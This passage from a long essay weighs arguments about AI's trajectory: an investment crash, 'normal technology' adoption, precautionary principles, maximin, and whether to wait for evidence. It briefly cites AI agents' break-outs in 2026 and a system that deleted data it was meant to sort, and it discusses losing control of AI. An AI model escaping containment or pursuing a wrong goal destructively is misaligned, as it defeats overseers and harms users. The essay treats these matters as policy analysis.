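Progress would continue even in a slowdown. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and adds 150 in a year, for a total of 250. If sales then stayed at 150 units a year and companies scrapped nothing, the total would more than triple over the next four years. GO-Science also expects that companies would keep finding better ways to use the AI they already had.

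But a mild slowdown in the growth of computing power would be a slump for the companies that supply it. In the same example, the world could expand its 250 units by 50% the following year by adding 125. Chipmakers' sales, measured in computing power, would then fall by 17%, after growing 2.5-fold the year before. If the price of computing also fell by 30%, their revenue would drop by 42%. Share prices that assume years of rapid growth would fall much further. The third premise is therefore more plausible than it looks, because AI can keep improving at a respectable pace while its suppliers go through a crash.

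Parekh (2026), in *'Bigger than a Breadbox' in AI*, discusses a Brookings Institution study that compares the AI build-out with canals, railways, electrification and highways, and says AI spending has passed the railways' "on paper". In one of the three scenarios in *The economic impact of AI*, from the blog Soft Machines, a crash endangers the whole financial system, companies write off their data centres, and people across the world lose savings.

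A crash of this kind would still differ from losing control of AI. In the Soft Machines scenario, scientists and engineers put the abandoned machines to good use, much as the railway lines outlasted Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s. A crash might leave people with more influence over AI, since companies short of money would find it harder to race. An argument that uses the third premise to support a warning about a point of no return changes the meaning of "break" partway through.

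A slowdown doesn't have to cause a crash either. If growth in AI computing eased from 2.5-fold a year to 1.6-fold, chipmakers could sell the same amount each year. Meanwhile, revenue from AI products might catch up with what investors had paid. This would take some luck, but nobody has shown that it is impossible.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best objection to the second premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect profound effects, but think these will take decades to arrive, however fast AI improves. Companies first have to build products with a better AI method, and most of the gains come later, when people and organisations change how they work.

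Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power barely showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they laid out whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training.

Adoption slows further where mistakes can hurt people. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which improved its test results but was useless for early warning. Outside such fields, many people use AI but spend little time on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

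Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI with methods they already use on other machinery and software, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving each system only the permissions it needs. Supervising AI would become a growing part of human work. They think companies will mostly want to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo has been cautious and has pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it.

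They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities for it. If they are right, AI could improve steeply for years while ordinary change continued, and the second premise would be false over the period that matters.

### Replies and answers

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander replied on behalf of the AI 2027 team that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

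Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that such surveys fail to distinguish light use from deep use. In one by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. For ordinary work in 2025, these measures of deep use were the better evidence. Adoption has since sped up. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

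Alexander's more important point is that the danger depends on who adopts AI. In AI 2027 the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, understand the technology better than anyone, and can use a new model as soon as it works. METR's October findings at Anthropic support him, since research there seems to have sped up while most of the economy carried on as before. Slow adoption by hospitals would do little to delay a point of no return that depended on a few laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay is no reason for reassurance about armed forces.

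They argue that recursive self-improvement in the laboratories won't produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are external, such as scarce data, slow experiments and human institutions. An AI can't remove those by improving its own design. Self-driving cars took two decades to learn to drive safely because developers couldn't let them practise freely on public roads. Alexander replies that a teenager learns in a few months, so the limit comes from how inefficiently current AI learns and could disappear. Both may be right about different tasks. An AI that learned more efficiently would need less practice on the road, but it would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish.

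Alexander also argues that gradual change isn't necessarily safe. Every point on the face of Everest is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, he writes, but nobody would want to ski down it. Critics in 2026 made the related objection that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. Electricity gave people better tools for carrying out their decisions, while an AI agent can make some of the decisions itself. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the "normal" AI future would be highly abnormal, with, for example, a public debate about whether machines were conscious and deserved legal rights.

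The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of its risks. In May 2026 they replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that their jobs forecast relies on slow adoption but their view of misuse doesn't, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Whether misuse gets worse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. So the slow adoption of electricity, which supports their jobs forecast, doesn't show that AI-assisted hacking will stay manageable.

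One of their directly testable predictions is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The tie is consistent with the prediction, but a clear lead for AI in 2027 would contradict it.

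By November their emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call for "dramatic institutional change", so they are not forecasting business as usual, though they still expect human organisations to set the pace of social change. Self-improvement, which the original essay barely discussed, is now one of their main research topics. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

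They have also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. When AI 2027 asked them what 2027 would look like, they replied that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". A planner who adopts that forecast should remember that if they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly.

### Can growth stay near 2%?

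The economist Charles Jones has described a scenario in which AI becomes extremely powerful but economic growth stays ordinary. US output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers hardly changed that rate, perhaps because each arrived as the gains from older inventions were running out. AI could likewise offset the fading gains from earlier technologies and leave growth near 2%.

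In the mechanism Jones worked out with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, total output is limited by "weak links", the tasks that AI improves least. Suppose everything people buy requires a fixed mix of tasks, and AI makes 30% of them, measured by cost, free. The money and labour saved can go into the other 70%, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43%. After that it stops rising, however capable the AI becomes. Spread over 18 years, a 43% rise is 2% a year.

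The same example shows how growth could become much faster than usual. If adoption took three years instead of 18, growth would be almost 13% a year during those three years. If AI and robots could do 90% of the tasks, output would rise tenfold. Growth therefore stays on Jones's path only if adoption is slow or there is a large, lasting set of tasks that machines can't do. Both are plausible for some years. The "Excel in prose" scenario on Soft Machines is a version of this path with slightly more growth. In it, AI does for written work what spreadsheets did for arithmetic, and productivity growth perhaps doubles, returning to the levels of the 1990s.

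Important changes could happen even if economic growth stayed ordinary. In the 30% example, AI has taken over nearly a third of the economy's work, but the growth figures look the same as before.

### How much the argument establishes

The premises establish little more than that some recent trend will not continue. The invented figures below show why this is much weaker than a warning about control.

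| Path to the end of 2030 | Chance of the path | What clearly changes | Chance of passing the point of no return on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing, effects spread fast | 25% | Work, security and politics | 20% |
| Inputs keep growing, effects spread slowly | 30% | AI companies and security | 8% |
| Growth in inputs eases gently | 30% | The pace of AI progress | 2% |
| Investment crashes | 15% | Markets and AI companies | 2% |

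Every path in this example involves some change, so a break of some kind is certain, but the overall chance of passing the point of no return is only about 8%. Doubling the chance of the first path to 50%, and shrinking the others in proportion, raises that overall chance to about 12%. Most of the disagreement about danger is about the figures in the last column, which are outside the scope of the no-default argument.

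A large break from business as usual could also leave people in charge. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) imagines AI that can do most office jobs but never becomes superintelligent, and calls effects at least that large "nearly certain" within five to ten years. In the scenario, AI research resists automation while unemployment and loneliness spread. Predictions of upheaval like this one need as much evidence as predictions of calm. The scenario has hiring for office work falling by more than two thirds by autumn 2026, but in May Thompson pointed to US unemployment below 5% and rising employment in jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

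The argument does succeed against people who treat business as usual as a forecast that needs no defence. Someone who expects a plateau should be able to point to larger training runs, at several companies, that bring little improvement on tests the models weren't trained for. CFG's imaginary last training run is a good example of such evidence. Someone who expects slow adoption should look beyond economy-wide averages and measure how much work AI companies and armed forces let AI do unchecked.

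## Is uncertainty by itself a reason for caution?

People who doubt both the forecasts that name a date and the assumption of business as usual still have to decide what to do about AI. They disagree about whether their uncertainty is a reason to slow down or to press on.

### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for continuing to develop AI. He published his essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), and then in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023).

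Cowen thinks most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change, and that AI will bring it. Nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do, he argues, and nobody can foresee more than the short-term effects of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely. He also distrusts long arguments for doom. He thinks it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society would hold together, so people who keep reasoning about the future become increasingly pessimistic.

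Cowen's second argument doesn't depend on how likely disaster is. He imagined a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answered that the calm of recent decades was ending anyway, so nobody could choose to stay on the ground. In his view, AI would at least bring immense benefits, help with other dangers and prolong American leadership. If Americans waited, China might build the dangerous systems instead, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He nevertheless supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

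Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to start from having no idea what will happen and conclude that everything will be fine. Suppose astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but hardly anyone would find that reassuring. Alexander tried three readings of Cowen's argument and rejected them all:

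- Inventions have never killed everyone, so the chance is very low. Alexander replies that the answer depends on the comparison. About a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent human-like species has succeeded a less intelligent one and wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%.
- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. By this method, anyone could make the starship safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit, such as missionary work or a need for uranium.
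- Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so the chance is zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33%. He also wrote that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but this rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. It gives 50% if the possibilities are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, but treating extinction, tyranny, prosperity and little change as equally likely gives extinction only 25%. Neither side can get a probability from ignorance alone, so Alexander's 33% has to come from arguments about AI in particular.

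Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development was happening anyway. Language models, he argued, were cheap, popular and useful to businesses and armed forces, and several institutions already had them. He also said Alexander had left out China and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities, and suggested that people can't make AI much safer until they see more of it. Alexander answered again, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* notes that the dispute was partly about whether he had misread the essay.

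Cowen's complaint is partly fair. The claim that nobody can stop AI isn't an example of the fallacy, because it is about what people can do, not how likely disaster is. But he also predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad and that governments wouldn't cooperate. If nobody can foresee the medium term, those predictions are as shaky as predictions of extinction. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* points out that he had also thought recent AI progress couldn't be predicted, and that some of the people now worried about controlling AI had predicted it correctly.

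Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cowen too. He shares Cowen's attitude to nearly every other technology and thought the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable, but he denies that extinction is one specific scenario. He thinks that once AI is much smarter and faster than people, most paths lead to people losing control. This kind of prediction is reasonable, just as a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without foreseeing a single move. As for the plane, Mowshowitz says that people who must fly eventually should first work on aircraft safety.

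He is less convincing when he argues that most possible minds, or most arrangements of matter, would be worthless by human standards. Developers train a mind, test it and discard versions that behave badly, rather than picking one at random. The real dispute is whether this process works. Counting possible minds can't settle that, just as counting possible reasons for the starship's visit can't settle why it came.

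### Choosing the convenient possibility

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord warns of a related mistake. A government minister learns that experts find a wide range of AI timelines credible, then plans for whichever is most convenient. Ord compares the minister to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider that outcome credible too.

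The mayor is probably right about the volcano, but the mayor's plan is still bad. Suppose an evacuation scheme costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm in an eruption. At a 20% chance of an eruption, the scheme prevents $10 million of harm on average, and it would be worth buying at any chance above 2%.

A mayor who treated the eruption as certain would make the opposite mistake. Abandoning the town for $30 million might look sensible if it were sure to save $50 million, but on average it too would save only $10 million. Likewise, someone who hears that an AI point of no return in 2027 is credible and acts as if it were certain has picked one possibility and ignored the rest.

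### Why a wide spread can raise the risk

Uncertainty about a risk can make the risk itself larger. Suppose someone finds three accounts of AI equally credible, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% under the first, 1% under the second and 20% under the third. The overall chance is the average of these, about 7%, although the middle estimate is 1%.

The mean matters here because the person will live in only one of these worlds and doesn't know which. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, but its drawbacks are as bad as a 2% chance of catastrophe. The measure removes only half a percentage point of risk by the middle estimate, which doesn't justify the drawbacks, but it removes 3.5 points by the mean, which clearly does.

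This happens because a low probability has far more room to rise than to fall. For people who think disaster is nearly certain, the spread lowers the overall estimate, so admitting they might be wrong should make them more hopeful. For example, someone who gives equal weight to risks of 30%, 90% and 99% has a middle estimate of 90% but an overall estimate of 73%.

Nearly all of the 7% comes from the 20% account, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to that account. If it deserves a weight of 5% instead of a third, and the other two share the rest equally, the overall chance falls to about 1.5%. The result also depends on whether the three numbers describe one person's uncertainty or three people's opinions. Some forecasters combine opinions by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the influence of one extreme answer and here gives about 1.3%. This is a reasonable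 way to discount someone who may have poor judgment, but a person who finds all three accounts equally credible should use 7%.

### The harms of caution

The same arithmetic applies to the harm that caution might do. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1%, 10% or 50% of these deaths, and the three guesses are equally credible. The mean is about 20%, twice the middle guess, so delaying such AI by a year would lead to about 12 million more deaths on average.

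With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by roughly 0.15 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting. If the risk is 7%, a year of extra alignment work would roughly meet that threshold by removing a fiftieth of the risk. Counting future generations would make the delay easier to justify, since extinction would prevent them from living. But some delays might not lower the risk at all.

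Caution could also concentrate power. Cowen said in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state against a danger that is far from certain. To stop everyone else from training powerful AI, a government would need extensive surveillance powers, which a later government could abuse. If only some countries held back, a less careful rival might take the lead. Suppose someone thinks strict worldwide controls could lead to permanent tyranny, and finds chances of 0.1%, 1% and 20% equally credible. The mean is again 7%. If tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe that the controls prevent, uncertainty strengthens the case against the controls as much as the case for them.

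Cowen's specific fears are debatable, since Anthropic and OpenAI's agreement on outside evaluators shows that competitors can sometimes cooperate. But both companies are American, and a promise to admit evaluators is much easier to keep than a promise to stop training.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, under which lack of proof is no excuse for inaction, has weak and strong forms. The weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on the stronger Wingspread statement, which calls for precautionary measures even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

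In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares many wordings of that principle, including four versions that Richard Stewart distinguished. All four apply to activities that might do substantial harm. The AI examples below are invented.

| Stewart's version | Rule | What it might mean for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Doubt about the harm doesn't rule out regulation | A government may regulate a model before anyone has proved it dangerous |
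| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which people have found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of the ability they expect to be dangerous |
| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | Every developer uses the strongest known monitoring and isolation |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | Nobody trains a more capable model without first showing that it is safe |

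Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but considers it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will pay for protection. In a 1990s poll, for example, nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem.

He rejects the strong form because it forbids every option. Almost any action creates some possible risk to health, safety or the environment, and so does doing nothing. The strong form would prohibit releasing a new AI model that might be dangerous, but it would also prohibit a regulator from banning the model, because the ban might lead to deaths by delaying a medical discovery.

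Sunstein argues that people believe the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, fear whatever comes easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease. In the debate about AI, people who fear a rogue swarm and people who worry about cancer patients waiting for a drug can both claim to favor safety.

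### Narrower principles

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacked an unusually crude version of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, his argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are usually about equally dangerous. But most versions require a serious threat, and in past cases one choice was often more dangerous than the other. For example, regulators who waited for proof that asbestos was linked to lung disease acted too late to prevent severe damage.

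*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends even the strong principle, treating it as a shift in the burden of proof. Firms would have to research the dangers of their products instead of leaving the public to discover them. This avoids the contradiction, because a rule about who must provide evidence doesn't order anyone both to act and to refrain. But the rule's effect depends on what counts as enough evidence. If companies had to rule out misalignment confidently, which METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's August report failed to do, the burden of proof would for now amount to a ban.

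The philosopher Daniel Steel treats the precautionary principle as a restriction on how people make decisions. It rules out any method under which uncertainty alone leads to inaction. For instance, a cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities is unsuitable when nobody can supply them. This is a good answer to the charge that weak precaution is empty, since a government could easily break Steel's rule. But the rule doesn't specify which precaution the government should take.

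Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, offers a principle that does settle which option to choose. It uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin needs no probabilities, but used without restrictions it leads to strange choices. Suppose one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, because 6 is better than 5. Yet the second is better on average unless the bad scenario is more than 89% likely.

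Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- People cannot know the probabilities, or can only guess them very insecurely. For losing control of AI, most people on both sides would agree.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. This is doubtful for AI. A healthy, rich country might give up faster growth without much regret, but a patient whom AI might cure would not.
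- The options that maximin rejects could end in an unacceptable outcome, and its own guaranteed minimum is acceptable. Extinction is unacceptable, but permanent tyranny would be too, so people have to check the worst case of caution as well.
- The threats are realistic. This excludes fantasies, but it also requires some judgment of likelihood, which maximin was supposed to do without.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI and concludes that governments should regulate it now instead of waiting for better numbers. He adds that regulation might still be wrong if its likely costs outweighed the harm it prevented. This qualification is sensible, but it replaces maximin with an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

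The next table shows how much depends on what a slowdown would achieve. The values are invented, and higher is better.

| Choice | If advanced AI is dangerous | If it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | −100 | +30 |
| Slow down together with rivals | −20 | +10 |
| Slow down alone while a careless rival goes ahead | −100 | +10 |

Slowing down together is the better choice under maximin, because its worst outcome is −20 rather than −100. It is also the better choice under minimax regret, which compares how far each option could fall short of the best alternative. Slowing down together could fall short by 20 points, and going ahead by 80. A person who maximises average value would slow down if the chance of danger exceeded 20%.

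But if rivals won't slow down, the results change, even though the uncertainty about AI is the same. Going ahead and slowing down alone have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret and the average both favour going ahead unless the danger is certain.

The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks Gardiner's principle is redundant. He argues that where its conditions hold, people reach the same decisions by treating the unknown outcomes as equally likely and picking the option with the best average. The two methods agree in this example, where equal chances give average values of −35 for going ahead, −5 for slowing down together and −45 for slowing down alone. Critics reply that assuming equal chances gives a false sense of control, as if the world were a casino with known odds. Alexander's 50% rule has the same problem, because its answer depends on how people divide up the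 possibilities.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should leave estimates of the chance of catastrophe out of their decisions, because nobody can produce reliable ones. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI catastrophe.

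One way to estimate the risk is to count similar events, as car insurers do. But nothing like human extinction caused by AI has happened before, and we can't learn from past animal extinctions whether superintelligence is possible or controllable. Another way is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

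A good track record wouldn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster exaggerates every risk below 1%, but this hardly affects her score. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

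They also argue that governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear them, and shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development.

Tokson replies that governments have long acted on risks they couldn't calculate precisely, including pandemics and climate change. If reasonable disagreement were enough to block a law, he says, many existing laws would have to be scrapped. He also thinks forecasters can estimate the parts of an AI disaster separately. AI already beats people at chess and Go, so superhuman ability in other fields is plausible. Some systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one that deleted the data it was supposed to sort. Humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

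These precedents make disaster conceivable, but they don't give a precise estimate of its probability. If a forecaster thinks each of three necessary steps has a chance between 10% and 90%, the chance of all three is anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also reports that most AI experts in a recent survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical answer reached 10% only when the question mentioned losing control, so the answers depend heavily on wording.

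Still, unreliable estimates don't favour going ahead. A forecaster who says one in a million when the true probability is one in a thousand will also have an excellent record until the event happens, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the estimate. If the probabilities are worthless, a low one is no reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is another forecast about an unprecedented event, so by their own standard it needs more than judgment to support it.

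They openly defend this unequal treatment, saying that the worried side must prove its case because it wants to restrict people's freedom. The Wingspread statement instead puts the burden of proof on the people who want to introduce the new technology. The two rules start from the same ignorance and lead to clear but opposite policies. Choosing between them is a political decision about whether developers should be free until someone shows a danger or restrained until someone shows that there is none.

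### Tiny chances of vast losses

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if extinction is bad enough, multiplying its badness by almost any probability gives an enormous number. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of 10²⁰ future people. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 100 million lives on average, and would be worth more than saving ten million people today for certain. Anyone could justify almost any policy this way, because nobody can check a probability of one in a trillion. An opponent could just as easily claim, with no way to check, that the measure raises the chance of extinction by the same amount.

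But people who worry about AI usually have much larger chances in mind. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the expected loss is about 31 million people now alive, not counting future generations. Governments also take far smaller chances seriously when they can measure them. Sunstein thinks it is worth spending a lot of money to eliminate a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, and he notes that American regulators applied a one-in-a-million threshold to cancer risks from food additives. The small probability in Pascal's wager is less of a problem than the lack of any support for it.

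Pascal's problem can still arise for someone who puts the whole risk at 7%. A single law or research project might change that risk by one part in a million, and nobody may know whether it would raise or lower the risk. So a large danger doesn't by itself justify every measure proposed against it.

### What caution needs besides uncertainty

For uncertainty to support a particular precaution, several other things have to be true:

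- There is some positive reason to expect the disaster, so that it is more than merely conceivable. The break-outs of AI agents in 2026 are one such reason, though a modest one.
- The possible losses from going ahead are much worse than the possible losses from the precaution, including the cures and freedoms that people might give up.
- The precaution would reduce the danger, even after rivals respond to it.
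- It would not create another danger of similar size.

The case is stronger still if people could undo the precaution but not the disaster, and would learn something useful in the meantime.

Suppose the overall risk is 7%, and a proposed measure would halve it if it worked. If the measure has a 30% chance of working, it lowers the risk by about one percentage point on average. A 1% chance that the measure itself causes an equally bad disaster would cancel nearly all of that gain. If the measure has a 60% chance of working, it lowers the risk by about 2.1 points, and more than half of that gain remains after subtracting the same 1% risk. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a treaty if only one of them expects China to keep it.

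Some measures can be justified on much weaker premises than others. Giving outside evaluators access to a company's models is a small burden, and it could hardly lead to a tyranny. A worldwide halt to training would have to be effective enough to justify years of lost benefits and the powers needed to enforce it.

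## When does it pay to wait for better evidence?

Someone who could take a precaution now or later may prefer to wait until people know more about the danger. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly with environmental examples. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in his work on the "irreversibility effect", reached much the same result. When people expect to learn more and can undo only one of two options, that option is worth more than its average return suggests.

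The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. The government knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because its plants might contain very valuable genetic information. Suppose clearing the forest now is worth 200. Preserving it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. At even odds, preserving it is worth 190 on average, so an ordinary comparison favours clearing.

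But the government could leave the forest standing for a few years, find out what it contains, and then decide. If the forest is valuable, the government keeps it and gets 320. If not, it clears the land late and gets 140. Waiting is worth 230 on average, more than either commitment. The extra 30 is the option value (strictly, the quasi-option value).

The gain from waiting disappears if the government won't learn anything in the meantime. It can also be small. In research on Costa Rica's forests described by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world, mattered considerably more.

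Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is like clearing the forest, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that holds the weights back for six months can still publish them later, so option value clearly favours caution for this decision.

### Precautions can be irreversible too

Many precautions also use up money or time that nobody can recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that this is a reason to wait for better evidence. A power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke can't get the money back if acid rain turns out to be harmless. But polluted lakes may never recover, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

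In Pindyck's simplest model, a policy permanently ends emissions of a pollutant, none of the policy's cost can be recovered, and the harm from each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society would adopt the policy as soon as its expected benefits matched its cost. Pindyck shows that society should instead wait until the harm per unit reaches γ/(γ − 1) times this break-even level, where γ (gamma) falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4% and harm that has no trend and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level. With a volatility of 40%, it should wait until the harm is 3.7 times that level.

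In this model, greater uncertainty is a reason to delay the precaution, the opposite of what the forest example suggests. But pollution builds up smoothly in the model, so acting late never means losing everything. Pindyck also describes a result by the economist Charles Kolstad: if the precaution involves no unrecoverable cost, people who expect to learn quickly should pollute less at first, but if it does, uncertainty could favour either more pollution or less. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, says that the unrecoverable costs of a policy often matter more than the irreversible damage, and re-examines that result for a tipping point that people could still avoid. Such a tipping point is a closer match to a point of no return.

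So the theory doesn't favour caution or delay in general. For AI, much depends on how easily a precaution can be reversed. A company that gives an outside evaluator access can withdraw it next week, but a country that halts AI research for five years can't recover the medicines it would have had in that time.

### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cost 1,000 if it is. Taking a precaution now costs 10 and prevents the whole loss.

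People who wait for full information pay for the precaution only if the danger is real, so if the information arrives in time, waiting costs 0.5 on average (5% of 10). If it arrives too late, they have no protection and lose 50 on average (5% of 1,000). Let q be the chance that it arrives too late. Waiting is better if

50q + 0.5(1 − q) < 10

which means that q must be below about 19%. Even though the danger is probably not real, waiting is a mistake unless the information has at least a four-in-five chance of arriving in time.

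The limit moves a great deal when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting, if in time | Cost of waiting, if too late | Wait only if the chance of lateness is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 19% |
| The danger has a 2% chance of being real | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 49% |
| The danger has a 10% chance of being real | 10 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| The precaution costs 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 50 | 49% |
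| People recover 6 of the 10 if there was no danger | 4.3 | 0.5 | 50 | 8% |
| The information misses one real danger in ten | 10 | 5.45 | 50 | 10% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to AI. If people can recover most of what they put into a precaution, they have little reason to wait. Imperfect tests also weaken the case for waiting, because a test that misses a real danger leaves people as exposed as a test that comes too late. But if the chance of danger is below 1%, this precaution isn't worth taking before the danger is confirmed.

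### Will the evidence come in time?

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't expect better evidence to arrive in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and calls for a pause in AI development now. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects that several of the most basic disputes about AI's future and safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

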